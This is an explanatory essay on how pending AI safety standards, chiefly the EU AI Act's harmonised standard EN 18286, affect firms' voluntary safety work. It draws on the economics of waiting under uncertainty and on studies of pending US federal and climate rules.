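# Do pending AI safety standards delay or speed up voluntary safety work?

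## What a pending standard is and how a firm can respond

A technical standard is a document in which experts set out requirements for a product, process or organisation, and ways to check them. Safety standards cover how a company should test a product, limit its risks and keep records of both. A *pending standard* is one that a government or standards body has announced, requested or drafted, but that is not yet final or not yet in force.

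The period between the announcement of an AI safety standard and the date it applies matters because it is long and companies keep selling AI systems throughout it. A company that knows a standard is coming can start the safety work early or wait for the final text. If most companies start early, the announcement improves safety years before the standard applies. If most wait, AI systems may be less safe during those years than if nobody had promised a standard.

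Standards written to support European Union laws took 6.1 years on average to get from official request to legal recognition, according to a European Commission figure in CEN-CENELEC's *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026). (CEN and CENELEC are the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standards, and they handle AI jointly.) In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms that it expects to cut the average to four years, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Four years is still a long time for AI, because developers update their models often, as Bisconti and Galisai point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026), and fine-tuning changes how a system behaves after its release.

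### How a law can lean on a standard

A standard is legally binding only when a law or contract requires compliance with it, but many companies follow standards anyway because their customers expect it. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. A committee that changes one "should" to "shall" late in the drafting turns a recommendation into a requirement for anyone who claims to follow the standard.

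Since 1985 the EU has written many of its product laws in two layers, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. The law states "essential requirements" in general terms, and standards supply the technical detail. A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support such a law. The EU's AI Act works this way for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

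A provider that follows a harmonised standard can benefit from a *presumption of conformity*. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, authorities must assume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. They can still try to show otherwise, but they bear the burden of proof, as the European Commission notes in its public answers on AI standards. A provider may instead prove compliance its own way, but it must then defend its method in detail. Bisconti and Galisai regard this as a serious handicap in AI, where the law describes outcomes and processes but doesn't specify designs.

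### One standard from request to legal effect

The standard EN 18286 has now completed all six steps that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard setting* lists: request, drafting, enquiry, formal vote, publication, and assessment by the Commission. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires of providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the procedures an organisation uses to plan, check and document its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first harmonised standard for the Act.

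**Request.** The Commission first asked for AI standards in 2023, before the Act became law, and issued an amended request in 2025. A request lists the legal provisions that the standards should support and sets target dates. A firm could learn from it that standards would cover ten subjects, including risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity, but could learn almost nothing about what they would require. The Commission takes 1.7 years on average to prepare and adopt a request, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity* (2026).

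**Working draft.** A joint committee, JTC 21, then wrote the text. CEN-CENELEC's rules keep working documents inside the participating bodies. Experts can apply to join through their national standards body, but everyone else had only titles and target dates. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* said that getting a clear picture had required insider access to meetings or piecing together fragments of minutes and draft work programmes. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman about this secrecy. In November 2026, the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* reported no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

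Nearly everything can still change at this stage. When the Commission reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail, scope, structure and how they fitted together. It also decided that ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management systems, could not serve as the standard for Article 17, because the two have different aims and define "risk" differently. A firm that had adopted ISO/IEC 42001 expecting Europe to accept it unchanged was therefore mistaken.

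The draft went out to public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18286*. At this stage outsiders can read the full text and comment on it, though they often have to pay for it. The German standards body DIN (2026) sold its bilingual edition from €149.80 and took comments until 20 April 2026. National bodies also have 12 weeks to vote on the draft under CENELEC's rules, and must justify any vote against it.

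The committee then accepts or rejects the comments and gives its reasons, according to *European comments resolution meeting* by the German workplace-safety commission KAN. If the accepted changes are significant, the committee should publish a new draft and hold a second enquiry, according to KAN's *European working group incorporates the comments*. A firm reading the enquiry draft can therefore rely on its subject and probably on most of its structure, but less on individual requirements.

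**Vote.** The national bodies then vote on a final draft whose content can no longer change. It needs at least 71 percent of the weighted votes to pass, according to Austrian Standards' *European Standards (EN standards)*. During the vote on EN 18286, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to iTeh Standards' *EN 18286*, a firm could be unsure only about whether the text would pass.

**Publication.** CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. National editions followed within days. Anyone could then buy the finished text, but following it brought no legal protection, because the presumption of conformity begins only when the standard is cited. On 21 July, a slide in the *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) from BSI, the British standards body,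 correctly listed the standard as not yet cited. But two days later, BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced the British edition and wrongly said it already gave the presumption of conformity.

**Citation.** After a standard is published, the Commission checks it against the law and can refuse to cite it. The reference to EN 18286 appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, three months after adoption. That was quick compared with 2024, when submission and citation together took 1.2 years on average across all harmonised standards. Member states and the European Parliament can still object to a standard after it is cited, and the Commission can withdraw the reference.

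The AI Act takes full effect only in 2028, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) notes, and its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. A provider that builds its quality system to EN 18286 today does so before those duties apply.

### Four ways to respond

*Voluntary safety work* is testing, safeguards, documentation or risk management that no rule in force requires of the firm. The term describes the work's legal status, not its quality. A pending standard can change how much of this work a firm does and when.

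One response is *waiting*, in which a firm puts off safety work that it would have done if no standard were pending. A firm that never meant to test its product is not waiting, even if it mentions the missing standard when asked.

*Pre-compliance* is the opposite course, in which a firm does now what it expects the pending standard to require. Firms can use a draft to do this. When the EN 18286 draft went out to enquiry, Prickett, in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime*, advised compliance managers to prepare for a final version by the end of 2026, though this doesn't show how many of them did.

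A firm may also try *rushing to market*, which means selling or buying products early so that they fall under the old rules. This only makes sense where the new rule exempts products already on sale or in use. It speeds up business without speeding up safety work, and a surge of sales before a deadline can look like confidence in the new standard when firms are trying to avoid it.

Finally, a firm can lobby to shape or stop the standard. It can send engineers to the drafting committee, file comments during the enquiry or ask legislators for a delay. Standard-setting is meant to include some of this. The Commission argues that drafting needs people with technical and industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory counters that a few large companies dominate the work on AI. The Commission reports that, in a 2025 questionnaire, more than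 half of JTC 21's experts came from civil society, public authorities or academia, or were independent. I would not rely on that figure, because we can learn little from a count of experts about who wrote the clauses, and the Commission has no official data on whom the members work for.

*Pre-emption by self-regulation* is a form of lobbying in which a firm takes voluntary action to make a mandatory rule less likely or weaker. It is hard to tell from pre-compliance because the firm may run the same tests and publish the same policy as one that is preparing to comply. The difference may only show later, if the threat of regulation fades and the firm stops the work.

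A single firm can do all of these at once. For example, a company that sells software for screening job applicants might read the draft on quality management and start keeping the records it calls for, which is pre-compliance. It might also shelve planned accuracy tests because the draft on accuracy is not public yet, which is waiting. Meanwhile, it might bring forward the launch of its next version, hoping that systems already on sale will escape the new duties, and its chief engineer might sit on the national committee and argue for a looser clause on human oversight. Whether this company "waited" depends on which piece of work is in question.

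### Knowing what the firm would have done anyway

We can't tell whether a draft standard delayed a firm's safety work or brought it forward without knowing what the firm would have done with no standard pending, which nobody can observe directly. This counterfactual problem affects even official findings. The second recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, stated that late standards and late national arrangements had made the compliance burden heavier than expected. That could equally describe a company that waited and then had to rush or one that started early without guidance and paid more as a result.

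Comparison-group studies deal with the problem best. A researcher takes firms that the pending standard will cover and similar firms that it will not, and compares how the two groups change after the announcement. The method depends on the groups being alike to begin with, and often they are not. For example, CEN-CENELEC reports that harmonised standards of European origin took 3.1 years to draft in 2024, against 2.6 years for other European standards. For standards based on international texts, the figures were 4.4 and 2.7 years. CEN-CENELEC concludes that the extra checks on harmonised standards are the main cause, and it may well be right. But the Commission requests a standard when a law depends on it, and experts would probably argue longer over such a text even if nobody checked it afterwards, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the checks from the effect of the law.

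Another measure is the adoption count, the number of products, certificates or published policies that exist at a given date. Adoption counts record what firms did, but on their own they don't show why. A count that rises while a standard is in draft may only reflect growing customer demand. It is stronger evidence of the draft's effect when it jumps just after the draft appears and nothing else happened at the time that could explain the jump.

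Surveys are weaker still. They reach many firms, and researchers can ask directly what a firm would have done without the pending standard. But the answers are guesses about a situation the respondents never experienced, and firms with something to show are more likely to reply. Interviews cover far fewer firms. They can show that a mechanism exists, for example that a manager froze a project on the day a regulator announced a new draft, but not how common it is. This ranking is rough, and a large, careful survey is better evidence than a comparison between badly matched groups.

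Companies' own public statements are the weakest evidence. A firm benefits from presenting work it would have done anyway as early compliance, and a firm that wants a rule postponed benefits from blaming its lack of progress on the missing standard. Either claim may be true, but the firm would have reason to make it even if it were false.

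## When waiting pays and when acting early pays

Suppose a firm sells AI software that screens job applicants, and a standard covering such software is due in a year. The firm has read the draft and is considering a safeguard, such as tests that every new version must pass before release. It can build the safeguard now or wait for the final text. A calculation with invented figures shows what the choice depends on.

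### A worked decision

The safeguard costs 100 to build now. With probability *p* it will meet the final standard as it stands. Otherwise the firm pays a rework cost, *R*, of 70. (This is a present value, meaning that the later payment is already discounted to today's money.) Acting now therefore has an expected cost of

100 + (1 − *p*) × *R*

A firm that waits builds the safeguard once, to the final text, and pays for it a year later. At a discount rate of 10 percent, 100 in a year's time is worth 100/1.1, or 90.9, today. But the firm spends the year without the safeguard and expects losses, *L*, from errors, complaints and customers who go elsewhere. Waiting costs

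100/1.1 + *L*

If *p* is 0.6 and *L* is 15, acting now costs 128 and waiting costs 105.9, so the firm waits. Each later row of the table changes one thing about this starting case.

| Situation | Act now | Wait | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case (*p* = 0.6, *R* = 70, *L* = 15) | 128.0 | 105.9 | Wait |
| Clear draft (*p* = 0.9) | 107.0 | 105.9 | Wait, by a little |
| Safe harbour (*R* = 0) | 100.0 | 105.9 | Act |
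| Higher losses (*L* = 40) | 128.0 | 130.9 | Act, by a little |
| One-in-three chance that the drafters abandon the standard | 118.7 | 75.6 | Wait |

A *safe harbour* is a promise by the authorities to treat a firm as compliant, or to penalise it less, if it follows a named text. If the promise covers work that follows a draft standard, the firm does not have to redo that work when the standard is final.

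Paying a year later saves the firm 9.1, so acting early is cheaper only if the expected rework, (1 − *p*) × *R*, is less than *L* − 9.1. In the starting case, the expected rework is 28 and the limit is 5.9, so waiting is cheaper. With nothing else changed, a better draft would have to raise *p* to about 0.92 to make the firm act early, or the losses from going without the safeguard, *L*, would have to rise to about 37.

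The firm in the starting case is waiting in the strict sense, because it would have acted if no standard were pending. Without a standard, the firm would have no rework to do, so the safeguard would cost 100 now or 105.9 if delayed a year. The firm would therefore build it at once, provided the losses would last long enough to justify building it at all.

The last row assumes a one-in-three chance that the drafters give up, which is roughly the share of proposed US federal rules that agencies withdraw. Early work would then need no rework, so the expected cost of acting now falls to 100 + (2/3 × 28), or 118.7. The expected cost of waiting falls further, to (2/3 × 90.9) + 15, or 75.6, because the firm may never have to build the safeguard. This assumes that the firm would build only if required to and would lose nothing by lacking the safeguard after the first year. A firm that wants the safeguard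 anyway would build it next year even without a standard, so waiting still costs it 105.9. Its advantage from waiting shrinks from 22.1 to 12.8, while the reluctant firm's advantage grows to 43.1. Doubt about whether a standard will arrive therefore discourages early work by firms that act only to comply, and slightly encourages it among firms that want the safeguard anyway.

*L* includes only the firm's own losses. The software may also wrongly reject applicants who never find out and never complain. If that harm adds another 30 in losses, the total cost to everyone is 135.9 for waiting and 128 for acting now. The firm still waits because the applicants bear the extra losses.

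### Why irreversible spending gives waiting a value

The calculation is a simple case of the theory of investment under uncertainty. A firm that postpones an irreversible outlay, meaning one it cannot recover if circumstances change, can learn more before it commits. Economists call the value of this chance to learn the *option value* of waiting. In the starting case, the option value is the 28 of expected rework that the firm avoids by reading the final text first.

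The economists Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel derived a formula for this value in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982). They assumed that a project's benefits and cost both change unpredictably over time and asked when the investor should commit. Investing uses up the option to wait, so the familiar rule of investing as soon as benefits exceed costs is wrong. In their simulations, it could be best to wait until the benefits were twice the cost. A safeguard that costs 100 and is worth 150 to the firm may therefore still be worth postponing, and an outsider who sees the delay can't conclude that the firm thinks the safeguard is useless.

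*Time-to-Build, Regulation, and Investment* (Jeon, 2024) reviews studies of American, Italian and other European firms, most of which find that investment falls as uncertainty rises. Exceptions include an analysis of US copper mining, which found that uncertainty encouraged investment in projects that took a long time to build.

Construction time also matters in Jeon's model, where a regulation stops a firm from selling a new product until some later date. If the product takes no time to build, the firm should never invest before the regulation ends, because its money would sit idle. But if building takes two years and the regulation will certainly end in one, the regulation doesn't affect the firm's decision. A firm that needs two years to set up a testing programme may likewise have to start before a standard is final if it wants to be ready on the day it applies. The parallel is imperfect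 because Jeon's regulation only delays sales and never changes what the firm has to build, so it creates no rework cost.

A firm can also do part of the work. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a company that can deploy an AI system now, wait, or run a small pilot first. A pilot earns nothing directly, but it teaches the company skills that make a later deployment more valuable. If the company then decides not to deploy, it loses only the cost of the pilot. Piloting is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of those skills exceeds that cost. Greater uncertainty about future AI, with the average forecast unchanged, makes both waiting and piloting more attractive, because the company can profit from good surprises and decline to invest after bad ones. It doesn't change the value of deploying immediately.

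Tewari also works out how faster technical progress affects the decision to wait. Leaving aside what a company learns by running the system, faster progress favours waiting if the chance that the company will want to deploy later is greater than the share of future improvements that a system installed today could absorb. For example, if the company is 80 percent likely to deploy next year and today's system could absorb only 30 percent of the improvements, faster progress is a reason to wait. That reason is weaker for a modular system, whose parts the company can replace separately, because it could absorb more of the improvements. Tewari works at a venture capital firm, and the paper is purely theoretical and covers AI adoption, not safety standards. But a safeguard designed around one generation of models can become outdated in the same way.

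The firm in the starting case can save money by splitting the work. Suppose 60 of the 100 pays for things that any version of the standard would need, such as logs and test data, and these prevent 10 of the 15 in expected losses. The firm builds them now and leaves the other 40 for next year. Its total cost is 60 + 40/1.1 + 5, or 101.4, which is less than the cost of either waiting or building everything at once. The saving depends on the firm correctly guessing which parts the final standard will need. If the committee changes the required log format, some of the 60 is wasted.

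### Acting early to influence the rule

The analysis so far has been for a firm that does not influence the standard, but a firm can raise its own *p* by successfully lobbying for clauses its product already meets. Economists have also studied how early action can influence a rule, mostly in environmental regulation.

The best-known reason for firms to act early is to pre-empt regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models consumers who want a stricter rule but must first pay to organise politically. If firms voluntarily clean up enough, the remaining gain from a rule is too small to justify that expense, and consumers don't campaign. The paper also found that firms cut their toxic releases more where membership of conservation groups, its measure of the regulatory threat, had grown. This fits the theory, but customers, employees and neighbours in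 those areas may also have pressed firms to clean up, even without the threat of a new law.

It seems natural that a likelier rule should produce more voluntary action. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, showed that it need not. In their model an industry chooses a level of voluntary clean-up, *V*, at a cost of *V*². A campaign group then decides whether to pay *k* to push for a law. If it does, the regulator proposes a mandatory level of 0.5, and the law passes with probability ρ. The group's expected gain from campaigning is ρ × (0.5 − *V*). To keep the group out, the industry must bring this gain down to *k*, so it needs

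*V* = 0.5 − *k*/ρ

If the industry does nothing, its expected cost is ρ × 0.25, the cost of the mandatory level times the chance of having to pay it. The next table uses these formulas with *k* = 0.05.

| Chance that the law passes | Clean-up needed to prevent a campaign | Cost of that clean-up | Expected cost of doing nothing | Industry's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0.038 | Act |
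| 50% | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.125 | Do nothing |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.198 | 0.225 | Act |

When the law has a 15 percent chance of passing, the group hardly expects to win, so a small concession is enough to stop it from campaigning. At 90 percent, the industry will almost certainly have to clean up anyway, and it can do slightly less by acting first. At 50 percent, the concession is expensive and the industry has an even chance of escaping the law, so it waits. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that an issue which slowly gains political support could therefore bring an early burst of voluntary action, a quiet period and a second burst. In their simulations, uncertainty about the group's campaign costs raised the best level of clean-up from 0.32 to 0.37 when those costs were high on average, and lowered it from 0.45 to 0.39 when they were low.

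The model has two weaknesses when applied to pending standards. It treats the industry as a single decision-maker, but each firm would prefer its competitors to pay for the concession. It also gives the industry no reason to act once the campaign has begun, because clean-up then changes neither the proposal nor its chance of passing. By the time a standard is pending, the campaign is usually over and a committee is already writing the standard. Applied strictly, the model therefore predicts that pre-emptive safety work comes before the official request and stops after it. Real legislators can still soften or drop a proposal if an industry seems to be managing by itself, so the industry probably still has some reason to act.

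A firm may also act early to signal that compliance would be expensive for it, because a regulator who doesn't know each firm's costs may go easier on those with high costs. Leniency is worth most to these firms, so they have the most reason to pay for voluntary work now if it will persuade the regulator. This leads to the odd prediction that firms with high compliance costs move first, and that some of them perform worse once the lenient rule arrives. The signal works only if firms with low costs don't find it worth copying and the regulator interprets it correctly. A regulator could just as easily take the early work as proof that compliance is cheap, and demand more.

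That second reading is close to the model in Urpelainen's *Frontrunners and Laggards*, where companies invest early because they want a regulation that will make it harder for new competitors to enter the market. The regulator wants to serve the public but knows little about costs, so early investment gives it useful evidence that companies can comply and stay in business. Only companies with low costs invest early. Urpelainen uses this to explain why environmental rules tend to cost less than forecast. The public may benefit, though it also ends up with fewer competitors in the market. Companies lose this motive to invest early if the rule would cost rivals no more than it costs the firm that moved first, or if the regulator has better information than the industry supplies.

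Both theories predict that some firms will act early, so a count of early adopters could not help to distinguish them. Because they differ on which firms act first, a case with data on compliance costs could help.

AI developers may have another reason to want a rule. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of a general-purpose system, which invests first, and specialist companies, which then adapt the system for particular uses. Suitable minimum safety levels for both sides can leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its share. A weak minimum for the specialists alone can reduce safety, because the developer can do less and leave them to make up part of the difference. A developer that expects such a rule could cut back while it is still pending. The model takes the regulator's decision as given, so it can explain why a firm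 would welcome a rule but not whether acting early would help bring one about.

### How an announcement can stall what already exists

These motives all make firms act sooner. But news of a future standard can also make firms delay, even if they face no rework cost, and the economics of product announcements explains how.

In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) studied goods that become more valuable as more people use compatible ones, such as telephones. Suppose an old technology is on sale and a better but incompatible one is coming. If nobody announces the new technology, new buyers choose the old one, its user base keeps growing, and the new technology may never catch up. If the new technology's maker announces it early, some buyers wait and the old technology's user base stops growing. The new technology may then win because of the announcement.

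The opposite problem is that nobody wants to be first to switch. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, cite Farrell and Saloner's comparison to penguins that want to dive for fish but fear that the first one in will meet a predator. Early adopters lose the benefits of compatibility until others follow. If that loss is large enough, everyone stays with a technology that most would like to leave, which economists call excess inertia. Markets can also have excess momentum, where newcomers switch too readily because they ignore the harm to people still using the old technology. Farrell and Saloner concluded that early announcements can therefore make society better or worse off.

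Part of a safety certificate's value to a firm comes from how many customers and auditors recognise it. When a government announces that a different standard is coming, the existing certificate starts to look temporary, fewer firms apply for it, and it loses value for those that already hold it. This reasoning applies much less to safety work that is useful regardless of what other firms do. A developer that tests its own system for dangerous errors learns about them whether or not its competitors run the same tests.

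Dranove and Gandal (2003) tested the theory on real sales in *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War*. DVD players had been on the American market for a few months when the retailer Circuit City announced DIVX, a pay-per-view rival, on 8 September 1997. DIVX discs would not play on DVD players, though DIVX players would also play DVDs. Circuit City gave no firm launch date, and DIVX took about a year to reach shops. Dranove and Gandal estimated that the announcement cut DVD player sales by about 20 percent between September and December 1997. They used monthly data from April 1997 to June 2000 and allowed for prices, seasons and the supply of films.

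The dip was brief. Fears of a format war faded in January 1998, when Circuit City admitted that DIVX was months away, and the company abandoned DIVX in June 1999. The statistical evidence is weak. The estimate falls short of the usual threshold for ruling out chance, and it depends on four months in the first year of a new product, with no earlier Christmas season for comparison. DVD sales had also been sluggish in the summer before the announcement, perhaps because rumours of a rival were already circulating. The study makes it plausible that an announcement can stall purchases for a few months. It doesn't show how long firms would put off safety work, and its buyers were choosing between rival products that no law required.

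The buyers' reaction in January 1998 also suggests that an announcement has less effect when people stop believing the date. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm modeled this idea with consumers who cannot afford to buy twice and must choose between buying the existing product and waiting for an announced one. The company's reputation affects whether they believe the announcement. Standards bodies also have reputations for how well they keep to their dates, but a missed date can affect safety work in different ways, depending on what firms expect next.

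### Predictions for the cases

If firms hold back because they expect to redo the work, early work should increase more when they can read a reasonably stable draft than when a government announces that a standard is coming. In the first table, the firm still fell just short of acting even with a clear draft, so clarity should matter most where the other conditions are already fairly favourable. Firms that start just as much work before they can see a text must have some other reason, such as pre-emption or customer demand.

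Firms should also move sooner where they can cheaply correct early work. A manufacturer that can fix a mismatch with a software update risks less than one that would have to replace equipment in the field. Each firm should start with the work that any version of the standard would require and leave work that depends on disputed clauses until last.

Repeated short postponements of a standard should delay safety work more than a single long one that firms believe from the beginning. A firm that would build the safeguard anyway, and loses 15 in every year without it, finds waiting less attractive the longer it expects to wait. If it knows the standard is five years away, it acts now, because acting costs 119.1 and waiting costs 124.6. (The expected rework is smaller than before because it lies further off.) If the standards body instead promises the text in one year and postpones it by a year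 each time, the firm faces the starting case again every January and waits every time. After five years it has paid more than if it had acted at the start. Firms that act only to comply will put off the work in either case, and will probably start earlier only when the deadline is both near and certain.

Customers can overcome much of this. A buyer who refuses to purchase an untested product raises *L*, and at an *L* of 40 the firm in the first table acted despite an unclear draft. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds a similar effect in a model of the AI supply chain. Companies that build on a provider's model bear costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, which gives the provider a reason to invest in safety. Competition among those companies generally increases the investment. The paper cautions that its equations may not match real markets and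 that a fuller model would let the companies differ from each other. The effect requires customers to notice the difference in safety and bear some of the harm. An employer who buys screening software may never learn that it turned away good applicants, and would then have little reason to pay for better tests.

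## Pending US federal rules on industry and climate

US federal agencies develop most of their rules in public. An agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and the public has 30 to 60 days to comment. The agency must consider the relevant comments. It then either publishes a final rule with an effective date or withdraws the proposal. Companies therefore often know about a rule years before they must comply with it, and researchers can use accounts, sales figures and emissions reports to study what companies did in the meantime. The research covers pollution rules and business regulation in general, not AI.

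### How long federal rules stay pending

*Follow the Pipeline* (Chang, Kalmenovitz and Lopez-Lira, 2024) uses the broadest data. It reconstructs the history of 42,934 proposals from the autumn 1995 to spring 2023 editions of the Unified Agenda. The federal government publishes this list twice a year to show which rules its agencies are working on, with a timetable of the steps taken so far. A proposal enters the data when the government first mentions it officially, sometimes before there is a draft to read, and leaves when the agency publishes a final rule or abandons the proposal.

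On an average day, about 3,500 proposals were pending. Of the proposals that agencies had resolved by spring 2023, 67 percent led to a final rule, 30 percent were withdrawn and the rest had mixed results. Agencies put about a quarter of all proposals on hold for a year or more.

Proposals that became rules took 640 days on average, and half took a year or less. Proposals that agencies withdrew had been pending for 1,222 days on average. When a proposal enters its fourth year, companies therefore have some reason to doubt that it will become a rule, and those that would act only to comply have a reason to keep waiting.

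### Costs and investment while rules are pending

Chang and colleagues wanted to know how these proposals affected individual companies, so they needed a measure of how many proposals mattered to each one. They used software to sort the proposals' vocabulary into 100 topics by grouping words that often appear together. The same software then estimated how much of each company's quarterly conference call with investors fell under each topic. A company's exposure is the sum, over all topics, of

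share of the call on the topic × number of pending proposals on the topic

Suppose a hospital chain spends 30 percent of its call on Medicare and 5 percent on pollution, and agencies have 60 pending proposals on Medicare and 40 on pollution. These two topics add 0.3 × 60 + 0.05 × 40, or 20, to its exposure. (The figures are invented, and a proposal that covers several topics counts partly towards each.)

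The researchers then followed listed companies from 2008 to 2021. They compared each company with itself over time, after removing effects shared by its whole industry in the same quarter. They also controlled for each company's size, debt, existing regulations and political risk. The table shows the change associated with a rise in exposure of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely companies differ), as a percentage of total assets. A dagger marks estimates too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

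| | All proposals | Significant proposals | Other proposals | Likely to become rules | Less likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead costs | +0.10 | +0.24 | +0.04† | +0.25 | +0.08† |
| Cost of goods sold | +0.31 | +0.36 | +0.22 | +0.70 | +0.07† |
| Net income | −0.11 | −0.45 | −0.01† | −0.22 | −0.13† |

For all proposals, overhead rose by about 2 percent and the cost of goods sold by 2 to 3 percent, relative to their sample averages. Capital investment fell by 0.085 percent of assets, or 3 to 4 percent of its average.

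Chang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is anticipation, in which companies spend money now because they expect a costly rule. If so, they should react more strongly to proposals that would cost more or are more likely to become rules, and the table's last four columns test this. Agencies classify a proposal as "significant" if they expect it to have an annual economic effect of at least $100 million or to raise new legal issues. The researchers estimated a proposal's chance of success from the length of its text and the record of similar proposals from the same agency and year.

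The other explanation is that uncertainty makes it valuable for firms to wait and keep their options open. A proposal unlike the agency's past work should create more uncertainty than a routine one. The researchers measured how far each proposal's mix of topics differed from that of the agency's other proposals. Exposure to unusual proposals was associated with a fall in capital investment of 0.29 percent of assets, while exposure to routine ones made no measurable difference.

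The results fit both explanations, and the tests don't cleanly separate them. A proposal can count as significant because it raises new legal issues, which also makes it uncertain. The test based on the chance of success avoids this problem, but its estimates for overhead and profits are too imprecise to show that likely and unlikely proposals differ. Companies may also expect higher costs from an unusual proposal than from a routine one. A company might then cancel a factory because it expects lower profits, without planning to reconsider once the rule is final. Evidence that investment recovered after agencies made their decisions would be a better sign that companies had been waiting.

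The measure of exposure is also rough. Average exposure is 34.8 in the most exposed fifth of companies and 30.7 in the least exposed, so the results depend on fairly small differences in what managers talk about. In about half of the calls, the leading topic was one the researchers label "Banking: credit and income taxes". Its typical words include "rate", "percent" and "annual", which managers of almost any company use when discussing results. The measure also counts proposals to relax rules along with proposals to tighten them. Companies in trouble may spend more and also attract more attention from regulators, and the controls reduce this problem but can't remove it.

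The effects were largest for small companies. Overhead rose by 0.21 percent of assets in the smallest fifth of companies in each industry and fell slightly in the largest fifth. A large company probably already employs people to track new rules, so one more proposal adds little to its costs.

The evidence on whether companies lobby to shape pending rules is weak, because the result changed direction between drafts of *Follow the Pipeline*. An earlier abstract reported that exposed companies spent more on lobbying. In the 2024 draft, exposure did not affect whether a company lobbied, and exposed companies that did lobby spent about $100,000 less a year. The researchers suggest that lobbying is less worthwhile when a company would have to influence many rules at once.

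Capital investment, which is spending on long-lived assets such as factories and machines, fell, but this does not show that safety work fell too. A chemical company that postpones a new plant also postpones the risks the plant would bring, and it may be inspecting its existing plants more carefully. Much safety work is staff time spent on testing, record-keeping and risk assessment. Companies usually book this under running costs, which rose.

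The rise in running costs doesn't show that companies did more safety work either, because a lawyer who tracks the proposal may cost as much as an engineer who fixes the hazard. Lower capital investment would mean less safety where the safeguard is itself a large asset, such as a filter on a power station's chimney, but the study doesn't separate such equipment from other investment. The study shows that pending rules affect companies' spending, but not whether they make companies safer in the meantime.

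### Climate disclosure before the Clean Power Plan

A study of one pending rule can show more directly what companies did about the problem. In June 2014 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed the Clean Power Plan, which would have limited carbon dioxide emissions from power plants. The EPA issued the final version in August 2015.

In *Online Appendix for 'Voluntary Climate Action and Credible Regulatory Threat'*, Hsueh (2019) tested whether the plan led companies to disclose more about their emissions. She studied the Fortune Global 500, the world's largest companies by revenue, from 2011 to 2015. Many of them report voluntarily to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that scores each report out of 100. Foreign companies could serve as a comparison group because, unlike American companies, they largely did not face the threat of the new rule.

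From 2011 to 2013, the two groups had about the same average score. In 2014, the American companies' scores rose more sharply than the other group's, as Hsueh explains in *Credible and Stable Regulation Encourages Voluntary Climate Action* (The Regulatory Review). American companies also became more likely to report.

After the proposal, American companies with an executive responsible for climate change were about twice as likely to take part as others. Among the companies that reported, those with such an executive scored about 14 points higher. About five of those points are a lead these companies had anyway, so only about nine are specific to the period after the proposal. In energy, utilities and materials, the sectors with the highest emissions, companies with a climate executive scored 8 to 18 points higher. Hsueh's explanation is that these companies could disclose with little extra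 effort because they already had the people to do it.

The similar scores before 2014 make the comparison more convincing, but other things also changed for American companies around then. In June 2013 President Obama publicly ordered the EPA to write the rule, and in November 2014 the United States and China jointly announced new climate targets. Annual scores can't separate the effect of a draft that companies could read from the effects of these announcements. Most of the companies also owned no power plants that the rule would have covered, so they were probably reacting to the general direction of American climate policy, and perhaps hoping for goodwill from regulators, more than preparing to comply with this rule.

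The plan never took effect. The Supreme Court suspended it in February 2016 while lower courts considered challenges to it. The Trump administration proposed a weaker replacement in August 2018 and repealed the plan in 2019. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, that the agency had lacked the authority for the plan's central idea of shifting electricity generation away from coal. A company that had rebuilt its operations solely to meet the plan would have spent the money on a rule that never applied to it, while one that had only published its emissions would have lost very little.

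Disclosure is easy partly because a company can disclose its emissions without reducing them. *Do businesses that disclose climate change information emit less carbon?* (2022) examined large American companies in the S&P 500 index, again using the Clean Power Plan as the source of regulatory pressure. Total emissions rose at companies that had adopted carbon management practices but had not taken further steps, such as having an outside auditor check their figures. By one measure, companies that disclosed basic information emitted less relative to the amount of business they did, but a growing company can become more efficient in this sense while its total emissions rise.

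The results also differed by sector. Companies that sell mainly to consumers disclosed a great deal whatever their emissions, which the paper calls "cheap talk". In the sectors with the highest emissions, companies that were already efficient used disclosure to show regulators and others that they were ahead. Those companies would probably have found a carbon rule relatively cheap to follow. This fits Urpelainen's theory, in which companies with low compliance costs move first, better than it fits the rival theory, in which companies with high costs do. The support is only indirect, because publishing a report costs much less than the investments in Urpelainen's model.

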